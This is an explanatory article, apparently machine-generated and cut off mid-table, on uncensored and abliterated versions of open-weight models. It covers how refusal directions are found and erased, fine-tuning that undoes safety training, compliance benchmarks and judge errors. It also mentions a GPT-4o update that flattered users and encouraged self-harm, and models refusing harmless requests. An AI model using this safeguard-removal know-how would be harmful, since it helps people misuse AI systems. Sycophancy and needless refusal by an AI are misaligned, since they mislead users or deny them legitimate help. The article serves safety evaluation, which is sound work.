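# Uncensored and abliterated versions of open-weight models in comparisons of AI permissiveness

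## What is being compared when an open-weight model is tested for permissiveness?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers, companies and governments test how readily these models help with dangerous requests, including those about biological and chemical weapons, and compare them with one another and with models that stay on their developers' servers. They usually test the version the developer published. Other people publish altered copies that refuse far less, under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", and the results for the developer's version may not apply to these copies.

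### Weights, safety training and refusal

Most of the models in these comparisons are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of its network affects the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access to these weights. Developers at the closed end, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights private and let people use the model only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the developer's machines. Developers at the open end post the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because most developers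 who post weights withhold the training data and code. The report estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. Pre-training on enormous quantities of text gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behavior through further training on selected examples (fine-tuning) and rewards for desirable outputs. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

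Developers of closed models add protections outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, and checks on who holds an account. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can switch off external filters. The effects of safety training are in the downloaded weights, but other people can undo them by retraining or editing the weights.

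Here, "original release" means the instruction-following model as its developer published it, with its safety training in place. Many writers call this the "base model", but engineers use that term for the model that comes out of pre-training, before it has been taught to follow instructions or to refuse. Even the specialist *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses "base model" to distinguish the published model from its uncensored variants. A reader who takes the term in the engineers' sense would compare an altered copy with a model that never had safety training, and would misjudge how much the alteration changed.

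### How a comparison produces a score

The tester sends the same set of harmful requests to every model under the same conditions and has a judge label each reply. The judge can be a person, another language model or a smaller program trained to recognize harmful text. A model's compliance rate is the share of requests it answers, so a model that answers 30 requests out of 50 has a compliance rate of 60%.

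Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 requests covering harmful instructions, misinformation, bias and breaches of regulation. DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. Sokhansanj left out well-known public collections of harmful prompts because the makers of altered models may have used them in training. A language model sorted each reply into one of six categories. To choose that model, Sokhansanj labeled 300 replies by hand and compared five candidates' labels with the human ones. On whether a reply complied, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 99.7% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B agreed 68.3% of the time.

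The scoring rule matters as much as the judge. Sokhansanj counted partial and full compliance together and everything else, including gibberish and software errors, as non-compliance. Under that rule, a copy that was damaged while being altered would look cautious rather than broken.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It compares eight automated judges with human labels on two of Meta's models. The human labels showed hardly any difference between the models under an automated prompt attack, which succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3. One widely used classifier put the figures at 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama-3 look safer, while a commercial moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama-2 look safer. The classifier missed many successful requests for fake news and fake reviews, and the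 moderation tool flagged refusals as harmful because they replied to questions about weapons. Under all eight judges, however, suppressing the models' internal pattern for refusal had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the prompt attack. A gap that large shows up even with a poor judge, but a difference of a few points between two original releases may come from the judge alone.

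Comparisons on biology are further complicated because many sensitive requests have legitimate uses. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 requests about protein design in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats the same task with three different target proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. They sent each request five times to 19 models and had three language models vote on every reply. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

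A high refusal rate did not prove good judgment. Weidener and colleagues also measured whether models refused the riskier requests in particular, using Youden's J, which subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked first on that index, with 0.787, but only seventh on overall refusals. Nine of 18 frontier models also tended to hedge on the riskiest requests and then help in part. A yes-or-no score can't record partial help, so two testers who classify it differently will report different compliance rates from the same transcripts.

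The same data raise doubt about whether a score describes the model alone. The provider of a model strongly predicted refusal, and 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models received the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect comes from how the model is accessed rather than from the weights alone. The instructions that a tester places before each request also affect refusal rates. When they tried four alternative wordings on a smaller set of requests, the rates for the Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those for the other models moved by 26.7 to 86.7. A test through an API therefore measures a model together with whatever its provider has added, while a test of downloaded weights on the tester's own machine measures only the model, so the two kinds of result in a mixed table are not directly comparable.

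### Permissiveness, capability and uplift

Permissiveness is how readily a model helps with harmful requests, and the compliance rate measures it. Capability is what a model can do and how well. Uplift is what its help adds to what a person could already find in public sources. People often treat a result about one as if it settled the others.

Permissiveness, capability and uplift are separate properties, as a harmless example shows. Suppose a watchmaker sets up several chatbots for its customers and instructs them not to explain how to take its watches apart, and a customer asks anyway. One chatbot declines, although its other answers show full knowledge of the mechanism, so it is capable but not permissive. Another answers but gets the order of the parts wrong, so it is permissive but not capable. A third gives a correct answer that matches, step for step, the service manual on the company's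 website. It is both permissive and capable, but it provides almost no uplift to a customer who has the manual.

Compliance, capability and uplift each need a different test. A compliance test needs only requests, replies and a judge, and a wrong answer can score the same as a right one. A capability test needs questions with known answers, and refusals can distort the result. A model that refuses every question on a chemistry exam scores zero, however much chemistry it has learned. To measure uplift, researchers have to study people. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares how people perform a task with an AI model and with some baseline, such as the internet without AI. Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole releases and argue that an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

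A high compliance rate on biological or chemical requests is therefore a reason to examine the quality and novelty of the answers, but it does not measure either.

### Derivatives and jailbreaks

Here, unless stated otherwise, a derivative is a copy of an original release that someone has altered to refuse less and then republished. The word ordinarily covers any model made from another, including many that have nothing to do with safeguards, such as open models adapted to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Derivatives in this narrower sense come in four kinds.

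- Fine-tuned derivatives have gone through further training on examples that teach the model to answer what it used to decline.
- Abliterated derivatives have had their weights edited directly, so as to suppress refusals without retraining.
- Merged derivatives combine the weights of two or more models, at least one of which already refuses less.
- Compressed derivatives are copies of any of these stored at lower numerical precision (engineers call this quantization), so that they need less memory and run on ordinary computers.

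The kinds overlap, since one person may merge an abliterated copy with another model and someone else may compress the result. Names are also an unreliable guide to how permissive a copy is, and only a test can establish that. Publishers choose the label "uncensored" themselves, and Sokhansanj notes that models with such labels may still refuse some requests. A copy without such a label may also refuse less than the original, because fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken safety training, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite.

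A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an unaltered model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or writing it in code. It doesn't change the weights, so the model will still refuse the next user who asks plainly. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open models, though the provider of a closed model can study the ones that succeed and train or filter against them. In an uncensored or abliterated derivative, the change is permanent and users need no clever wording. For that reason, Sokhansanj wrote nearly all of the 50 test requests as direct questions and included only three jailbreak prompts, none of them sophisticated.

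A tester who tries jailbreaks on an original release learns how well its safety training withstands clever prompts, but not how the model behaves once someone has removed that training. Jailbreaks also require some effort from each user, even if only to find and copy a prompt that works. With a derivative, one skilled person does the work once and everyone else downloads the result. Tse and colleagues single out this division of labor when they ask which users could realistically misuse an open release.

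### One closed model, a family of open ones

A closed model is whatever version its developer currently serves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which was being downloaded more than three million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI could not have reversed that release because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Closed models also change between versions, and some developers let customers fine-tune them, which can weaken safeguards too. But the developer can inspect and undo these changes because they happen on its own servers.

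Casper and colleagues describe how open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries. No central record tracks these stages. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer assessing an open model before release must consider a distribution of possible variants, while the developer of a closed model can consider a single deployed system.

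Published comparisons nonetheless tend to give each release one row. *RefusalBench* tests open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super through a commercial API, in the versions their developers published. Testers who use such services will seldom come across other versions. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on a large service that offers many providers' models through a single API. People who run models on their own computers have a much wider choice.

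To give an open-weight release a single permissiveness score, a tester must choose which version to test. The options include the original, the copy that refuses least, the most downloaded copy, or a copy the tester modifies to remove refusals. Testing the original measures the developer's safety training, while testing the least restrictive copy measures how much help a person can get from the release by downloading that copy instead.

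## Why can refusals be removed without removing knowledge?

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, and an altered copy adds to what the original release makes available only if it keeps that knowledge. Researchers have traced much of the refusal behavior that safety training produces to a simple pattern in a model's internal activity, which anyone with the weights can suppress.

### Refusal as a direction

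As a language model processes a request, each stage of its network passes a list of several thousand numbers to the next. Just as two numbers can describe an arrow on a sheet of paper, by how far it reaches across and how far up, these numbers describe an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. Requests that have something in common tend to produce arrows that lean the same way, and researchers call that shared lean a direction. They had already found directions for a text's topic, language and sentiment. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one that controls refusal.

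"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" covers 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found candidate directions by comparing its average activations on harmful requests with those on harmless ones. They then removed the most effective direction from the model's activations while it responded to 100 harmful requests. Models that had refused nearly all of these requests largely stopped refusing. When the researchers added the direction during 100 harmless requests, the models refused those. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B said it could not list three health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

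Removing the refusal direction stops most refusals, and adding it produces them, so the direction affects whether the model refuses. The difference between the two averages is only a correlation and could not show this by itself. Harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and topic, so a direction could separate the two groups without having anything to do with the decision to refuse.

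Each test also covers a weakness of the other. Removing the direction could stop refusals by breaking the model, because a model that produces gibberish doesn't refuse either. But that damage would not explain why adding the same direction produces a fluent refusal with reasons. Adding the direction could force a refusal by a route the model never normally takes, but the removal test shows that its ordinary refusals depend on the direction. Arditi and colleagues therefore call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats this use of intervention as the standard for claims about what happens inside a model. It reports only behavior, mainly because its own internal measure relied on correlation.

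Erasing a direction while a model runs does not change the stored weights. Arditi and colleagues proved that editing the weights directly has an identical effect, because the edited model can no longer produce any activity along that direction. Abliteration is based on this edit, which needs no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

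Some edited models complied more than others. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 72B gave harmful answers about 78% of the time, with or without its developer's default instructions in front of the request. The edited Llama-2 70B did so 62.9% of the time without Meta's default instructions and only 4.4% of the time with them. Meta's instructions contain explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that their content did not fully explain the difference. A tester who runs an abliterated copy under one set of instructions may therefore badly misjudge how it behaves under another.

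### Why the knowledge stays

Suppose a model's activity had only two dimensions. The horizontal axis shows the subject of a request, and the vertical axis shows how strongly the model tends to refuse. A question about why bread rises produces an arrow that ends 1 unit across and 0 up. A question about picking a lock produces one that ends 4 across and 3 up, and the model refuses to answer.

Flattening the vertical axis sets every height to zero. The bread arrow stays where it was, and the lock arrow now ends 4 across and 0 up. This removes the signal to decline, but the two questions are still 3 units apart in subject. The later stages of the network therefore still receive the signal that the question is about locks, and they draw on what the weights hold about that subject.

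Erasing the refusal direction leaves the subject axis intact because the two are at right angles. If they were at 60 degrees, erasing the refusal direction would shorten an arrow along the subject axis by about 13%, and some information about the subject would be lost. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so erasing one usually removes little from the other.

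Removing one direction can still affect another, even when the two are at exact right angles. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) erased one of two such directions and found that the other weakened in later layers of the network, which mix the two. Geometry makes it plausible that knowledge survives the removal of refusals, but only tests can confirm it. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, scores for general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed close to those of the original models, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell.

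Recognition of harm could also share a direction with refusal. Arditi and colleagues conceded that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and found that a model's activity at the end of the user's request grouped requests by whether they were harmful. Just before the reply began, the activity grouped them by whether the model was going to refuse.

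To test for causal effects, Zhao and colleagues gave models harmless requests and then asked whether each one could do harm. Pushing the models' activity along the harm direction switched their answer from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although the same push makes models refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore refuse a request it still classes as harmless. The researchers also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model continued to class the request as harmful.

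Later work supports the distinction but makes it less sharp. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that pushing along the harm direction reversed 33% of one Qwen model's judgments and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's, a real but partial effect. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the harm and refusal directions lie close together, with a similarity between 76% and 97% of the attainable maximum. Suppressing refusal may therefore also weaken a model's ability to recognize harm. Losing that ability is different from forgetting chemistry or biology, and it would not make the model's answers less useful to someone who wants to misuse them.

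### Is there really only one direction?

Wollschläger and colleagues dispute the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They used a computer search to find directions that met two conditions, rather than comparing averages. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without affecting harmless conversation. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A three-dimensional cone spreads out from the origin like a wedge, and every direction inside it controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

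Directions inside one cone might all be versions of the same mechanism, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions where erasing one barely affected the others anywhere in the network. They found several, each less effective than the last. In the smallest Gemma model, erasing several together suppressed refusal more than erasing one, as expected if each controlled a different part of refusal. They also found text inputs that weakened one of the directions, which is evidence that the model's normal processing affects it and that it is not just a product of the search.

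In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) distinguished refusals by their reasons. A model may refuse because a request is dangerous or too vague, because the model lacks the ability to fulfill it, or because the user treats the model as a person. The researchers derived directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the Gemma model, most pairs of directions were roughly 50 to 70 degrees apart, and a few were close to a right angle.

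Yet these different directions had much the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them. Refusals of harmful requests rose, and so did mistaken refusals of harmless ones. At the strength they report for the Gemma model, each of the 11 directions brought both rates above 90%. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. One direction led the model to stress that it was not human, another to say that it did not understand, and others to warn about harm or the law.

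Differences are hard to see when rates are this close to 100%, but Joad and colleagues saw the same broad pattern with weaker pushes. The direction for incomplete questions did not fit this pattern well, as it raised refusals much less in Llama 3 8B and hardly at all in Qwen 7B.

Erasing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than adding them did. Erasing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, impossible or addressed to the model as a person. Erasing a direction drawn from all 11 kinds removed about 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues explain both results by suggesting that all kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, while specialized features shape particular kinds. That would also explain why directions at different angles have similar effects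 when added.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the claim that one direction is enough to control safety refusals as if it meant that only one such direction exists. Evidence supports the first claim well but contradicts the second. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two small models, one direction provided nearly all the control over safety refusals, and adding more had little further effect. Different statistical methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well.

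Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Erasing the safety direction did little to stop those refusals, and even sets of five directions derived from refusals of harmless requests did not reliably control them. Mistaken refusals may be harder to remove for a similar reason. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activity is concentrated in fewer dimensions during refusals of harmful requests than during mistaken refusals of harmless ones.

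All this evidence comes from particular models, most of them small by current standards, and model families may differ. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares four models. The refusal decision appears to depend on harm in two of them and on broader moral content in a third, while the evidence for the fourth is unclear. Arditi and colleagues described their result as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find the refusal direction.

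For anyone testing derivatives, the dispute bears more on how completely abliteration removes refusals than on whether it can work. An abliterated copy may have lost most of its safety refusals and still decline other requests, so a refusal does not show that the alteration failed. Another copy may also suppress a part of refusal that the first left intact, so one copy's score is not an upper limit on how permissive the release can be made.

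### Fine-tuning, the older route

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that further training on 10 harmful examples made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction, and that harmless data also weakened safeguards, but less (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used fine-tuning to cut Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusals of harmful requests to about 1%, with almost no change in its scores on two general tests (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023).

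Fine-tuning changes behavior differently from abliteration, but it also leaves much of the underlying information in place. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed its internal signal of harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar result for three models that write code. After harmful fine-tuning, the models overwhelmingly complied with harmful requests. Yet given one harmful and one harmless request, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity would still have ranked the harmful one higher more than 97% of the time. Because this result is a correlation, it shows that the information is still there but not that the original safety mechanism is intact.

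*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) contrasts refusal training with unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove hazardous knowledge by editing the weights until the model can no longer produce it. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights and teaches the model to decline requests for it. Because this training mostly affects whether the model answers, anyone who undoes it recovers knowledge that the original release already contained.

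## How much more do derivatives comply than the original releases?

Derivatives answer most of the harmful requests that well-guarded original releases refuse. In a test of 25 models, derivatives complied with 80.0% of requests on average, and originals with 19.2%. The difference for any one release can be much larger or smaller, because it depends on how much the original refused.

### Twenty derivatives and five originals

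These averages come from *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, in which Sokhansanj tested 20 derivatives, with five original releases as controls. Scores varied by similar amounts within each group, with standard deviations of 11.4 and 12.0 percentage points. The averages differ by about 61 points, roughly five times that spread, so a few unusual models could not account for the gap.

A keyword search of a large model-sharing site had turned up 8,608 collections of model files, too many to test, so Sokhansanj used a script to choose 20. The script kept models that ran on local hardware and whose descriptions suggested that someone had altered them to refuse less. It dropped a format specific to Apple computers, which would have duplicated other entries. It then ranked the models by number of parameters, with a bonus for those released in the previous six months, kept the top one in each family, and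 selected the 20 highest-ranked of those.

This procedure favors large, recent models over typical ones. The most common size in the whole collection was about 8 billion parameters, but the smallest derivative in the sample has about 14 billion. Half of the 20 derivatives come from Alibaba's Qwen models, two of them by way of DeepSeek. The script also didn't use download counts to rank candidates, so 80.0% doesn't estimate how the copy a typical person downloads would behave.

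The five controls are two sizes of Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on text from R1. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 derivatives descend directly from one of these. The averages therefore compare two groups of models, not derivatives with their own originals, and part of the gap could come from the mix of families in each group. DeepSeek's model also raises the controls' average considerably, because it complied with 39% of the requests without any alteration, while the other four complied with 18% or less. Without it, the controls would average about 14%, and the gap would grow to about 66 points.

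A matched test avoids this problem by comparing each original with an altered copy of itself. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes one by the AI safety vendor Alice. Six models had consistently refused dangerous requests, including some about biological and chemical weapons, but complied with 96% to 100% of them after alteration. Attempts to remove refusals do not always produce such high compliance, and two of the models that Arditi and colleagues edited fell well short of it.

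Sokhansanj's averages are limited evidence about biological and chemical misuse because none of the requests asks about biological or chemical weapons, though one asks about making an illegal drug. Roughly half of the requests concern matters that Chinese regulations restrict, including political writing that is legal in many other countries, and more than a quarter relate to European Union rules. The scoring rule counts agreeing to write a political post the same as agreeing to help with a crime.

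The scores depend on the mix of requests. Derivatives of DeepSeek's models complied with 80% of the requests tied to EU rules and 74% of those tied to Chinese rules, but only 50% of the general ones. Across all the derivatives, compliance rose least on requests for biased or stereotyped statements, and Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove safeguards may not prioritize bias. On requests labeled as harmful instructions, average compliance rose from about zero in the originals to more than 75% in the derivatives. The overall gap may therefore understate the difference for dangerous requests, but only three requests had that label.

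Damage to the altered models explains little of their remaining non-compliance. The derivatives produced nonsense 2.6% of the time and failed with an error 0.6% of the time, while the originals did neither. Sokhansanj counted both as non-compliance, which lowered the derivatives' average by at most about three points. Most of the other non-compliant replies were ordinary refusals, although the models' publishers had advertised few or no refusals.

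Sokhansanj found no clear relationship between a derivative's size and its compliance rate. The sixth most compliant had about 14 billion parameters, fewer than many that ranked below it, and the second was a copy compressed to 5-bit precision. The original models' refusal rates did not predict those of their derivatives either. The Qwen originals refused more than Llama 3.1 70B did, yet some Qwen derivatives ranked near the top for compliance and the Llama derivatives ranked near the bottom. The most compliant derivative, which answered nearly every request, was a merge, and it complied more often than one of the models it combined. A modest effect of size could easily go unnoticed among only 20 models that also differ in family and method of alteration.

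### How a weak judge can distort a ranking

All these percentages depend on the judge that labeled the replies. Sokhansanj checked five candidate judges against human labels, measuring how often each judge chose the same one of six categories and, less strictly, how often it agreed on whether the reply complied.

| Judge | Same category | Same verdict on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
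| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B misjudged compliance in 95 of the 300 hand-labeled replies. If it erred equally often on replies that complied and replies that did not, a derivative that actually complied with 80% of requests would score about 61%, and an original that complied with 19% would score about 39%. The measured gap would be 22 points, when the true gap was 61.

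Errors spread evenly like this shrink the differences between models but usually don't change their ranking. The ranking can change when a judge makes more errors on some models than on others. For example, one model might comply with 60 of 100 requests and always answer plainly, while another complies with 70 but begins 30 of those replies with a warning. A judge that mistakes every warning for a refusal would score them at 60% and 40% and rank the more permissive model as safer.

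In Sokhansanj's earlier scoring, with the distilled DeepSeek model as judge, the averages were 74.1% for the derivatives and 18.8% for the originals. With GPT-5 as judge, the derivatives' average was about six points higher, while the originals' was almost the same. Rescoring can therefore affect the two groups unequally, though the change of judge may not be the only reason for the difference.

Because Sokhansanj was the only human annotator, GPT-5's near-perfect agreement with the human labels shows only that it could reproduce one person's reading of the replies. A second annotator would have shown how often two people disagree, for instance about whether a vague answer counts as partial compliance.

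The exact ranking of the derivatives would be uncertain even if the judge made no errors. With 50 requests, chance in which requests are included typically shifts a score near 80% by about 6 points in either direction, so two derivatives a few points apart could easily swap places on another 50 requests of the same kind. The gap between the derivatives and the originals is far too large for this kind of chance to explain.

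### Terrorist misuse and hedged compliance

A second comparison uses more dangerous requests, including some about chemical weapons. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) presents a pilot in which the nonprofit graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The requests covered 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist misuse the organization has cataloged.

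Two of the 27 models were abliterated derivatives published by third parties. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests (about 90 each, if every model received the same number). Tech Against Terrorism included these two as a worst case, so their scores do not show how a typical derivative behaves.

Full refusals made up 57% of all replies in the pilot and about 61% of replies from the 25 models other than the two derivatives. If everything short of a full refusal counts as compliance, those 25 models complied about 39% of the time, and the two derivatives were 50 and 61 percentage points higher. That is close to the gap in Sokhansanj's test, even though the requests and most of the models were different.

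Whether every reply short of a full refusal should count as compliance is debatable, however. The largest group of such replies, 15% of all replies, was what Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance, in which a model opens with a refusal or a warning and then supplies the content anyway. A person who wants the content still gets it, but a tester who read only the opening lines would record these replies as refusals and report a refusal rate of 72% instead of 57%.

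Hedged replies can also distort the comparison between an original and its derivative. Suppose an original refuses 60 requests out of 100, hedges on 15 and answers 25 plainly, while its derivative refuses five and answers 95 plainly. The gap is 55 points if hedged replies count as compliance and 70 if they count as refusals. If the derivative still added warnings to its answers, counting those answers as refusals would cause the opposite error by making it look more cautious than it is. Testers can avoid both errors by reading or grading each reply in full and reporting hedged compliance separately.

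The gap also depends on the stated purpose of a request. When Tech Against Terrorism presented a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose, average compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was identical. A derivative that complies with everything is therefore 83 percentage points above the average model when the stated purpose is harmful, and 58 points above it when the stated purpose is research. A tester who uses only openly malicious requests will find a larger effect from removing safeguards than one who writes requests as a careful attacker might.

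Refusal rates also vary by subject. The models in the pilot refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning improvised chemical weapons, so removing every refusal would raise average compliance much more on explosives. The pilot collected nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models across 26 kinds of misuse, which is only three or four per model for each kind. These figures therefore describe the models as a group and can't be used to rank individual releases by subject.

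### Releases with little refusal to remove

The four models that ranked lowest for safety in the pilot were the two derivatives and two Mistral models, which Tech Against Terrorism tested in their original form. An original release can therefore be permissive enough to rank alongside derivatives whose refusals have been removed.

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on tasks in offensive cybersecurity and in dual-use biology, meaning biology with both legitimate and harmful applications. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Because the original GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, an altered copy could not refuse fewer.

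GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious purpose in a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), even when testers added a publicly known jailbreak (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). But it refused none of 10 longer tasks to develop working exploits for software flaws, which did not openly state a malicious purpose. Removing its refusals could therefore make it much more compliant on the first set of requests without changing its compliance on the second.

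CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested but much more often than the American ones. So GLM-5.2 still had some biological refusals that an altered copy could lose, despite SaferAI's result. The two organizations used different tasks, and a model that helps with every dual-use task may still refuse a more sensitive question. The comparison also favored the American models, because CAISI ran them with their providers' filters on and ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with no added protection. CAISI tested no abliterated copies. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

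Other recent open-weight releases seem to resemble GLM-5.2 in the cyber domain. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that safeguards did little to impede its cyber tests of such models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

A derivative's compliance rate can exceed the original's by at most the share of requests that the original refuses. Suppose three originals comply with 5%, 40% and 90% of a set of requests, and an altered copy of each complies with 95%. The originals' scores then understate the altered copies' compliance by 90, 55 and 5 points. A table of originals would show the first release as by far the safest, although the altered copies are equally permissive. Real derivatives don't all reach the same score, as the spread in Sokhansanj's sample shows, but compliance can rise most in the releases that originally refuse the most, so the scores of the releases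 that look safest are potentially the most misleading.

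## Is a derivative that complies also capable?

A derivative that answers every dangerous request is of little use to an attacker if its answers are wrong. In tests of both knowledge and compliance, altered copies usually keep most of the original model's knowledge, so removing refusals generally exposes real capability. But some copies get worse at mathematics or ordinary questions, and some behave differently on tasks unrelated to refusal.

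### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

The most direct test would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and check its answers against those of experts. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, know of no such benchmark and warn that publishing one could itself be a security risk. Their toolkit, which the safety research organization FAR.AI released in July 2025, combines two safer tests instead. One measures how accurately a model answers multiple-choice questions on hazard-related science, and the other measures how often it complies with openly dangerous requests. Multiplying the two results gives the model's effective dangerous capability, E:

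E = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the change in E when someone removes the safeguards:

safety gap = E after removal − E before removal

The formula multiplies knowledge by compliance, so a high score requires both. A model that can answer 80% of the questions correctly but refuses every dangerous request scores zero.

The accuracy figure comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are about biology. The questions test knowledge that someone working on a weapon might need, but leave out the most sensitive material. Dombrowski and colleagues scored the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than a written reply, so even a model that would have refused received a score. To measure compliance, they used a language model to write 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons,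 chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated judge to decide whether each reply complied.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied both tests to models from Meta's Llama 3 family with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. The paper reports compliance of up to 95% after the safeguards were removed, but a few of the abliterated copies complied slightly more often than that.

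As an example with rounded figures, suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model and leaves accuracy unchanged. The safety gap is then 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.495 for the smallest model and 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.765 for the largest.

Both gaps are inflated by guessing, since a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction subtracts that quarter and rescales the rest, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

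corrected accuracy = (A − 0.25) / 0.75

After the correction, an accuracy of 55% becomes 0.40, and 85% becomes 0.80. The gap falls to 0.36 for the smallest model and 0.72 for the largest, so the largest model's gap is now twice the smallest's, up from about one and a half times. Raw scores therefore make small models look more dangerous than they are and understate how much capability grows with size.

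The measured gaps are smaller than those in the illustration, because not every copy reached 95% compliance. The values that Dombrowski and colleagues report for biology give these results:

| Llama 3 model | Removal method | Compliance before | Compliance after | Accuracy after | Safety gap | Gap corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Abliteration | 2% | 67% | 56% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
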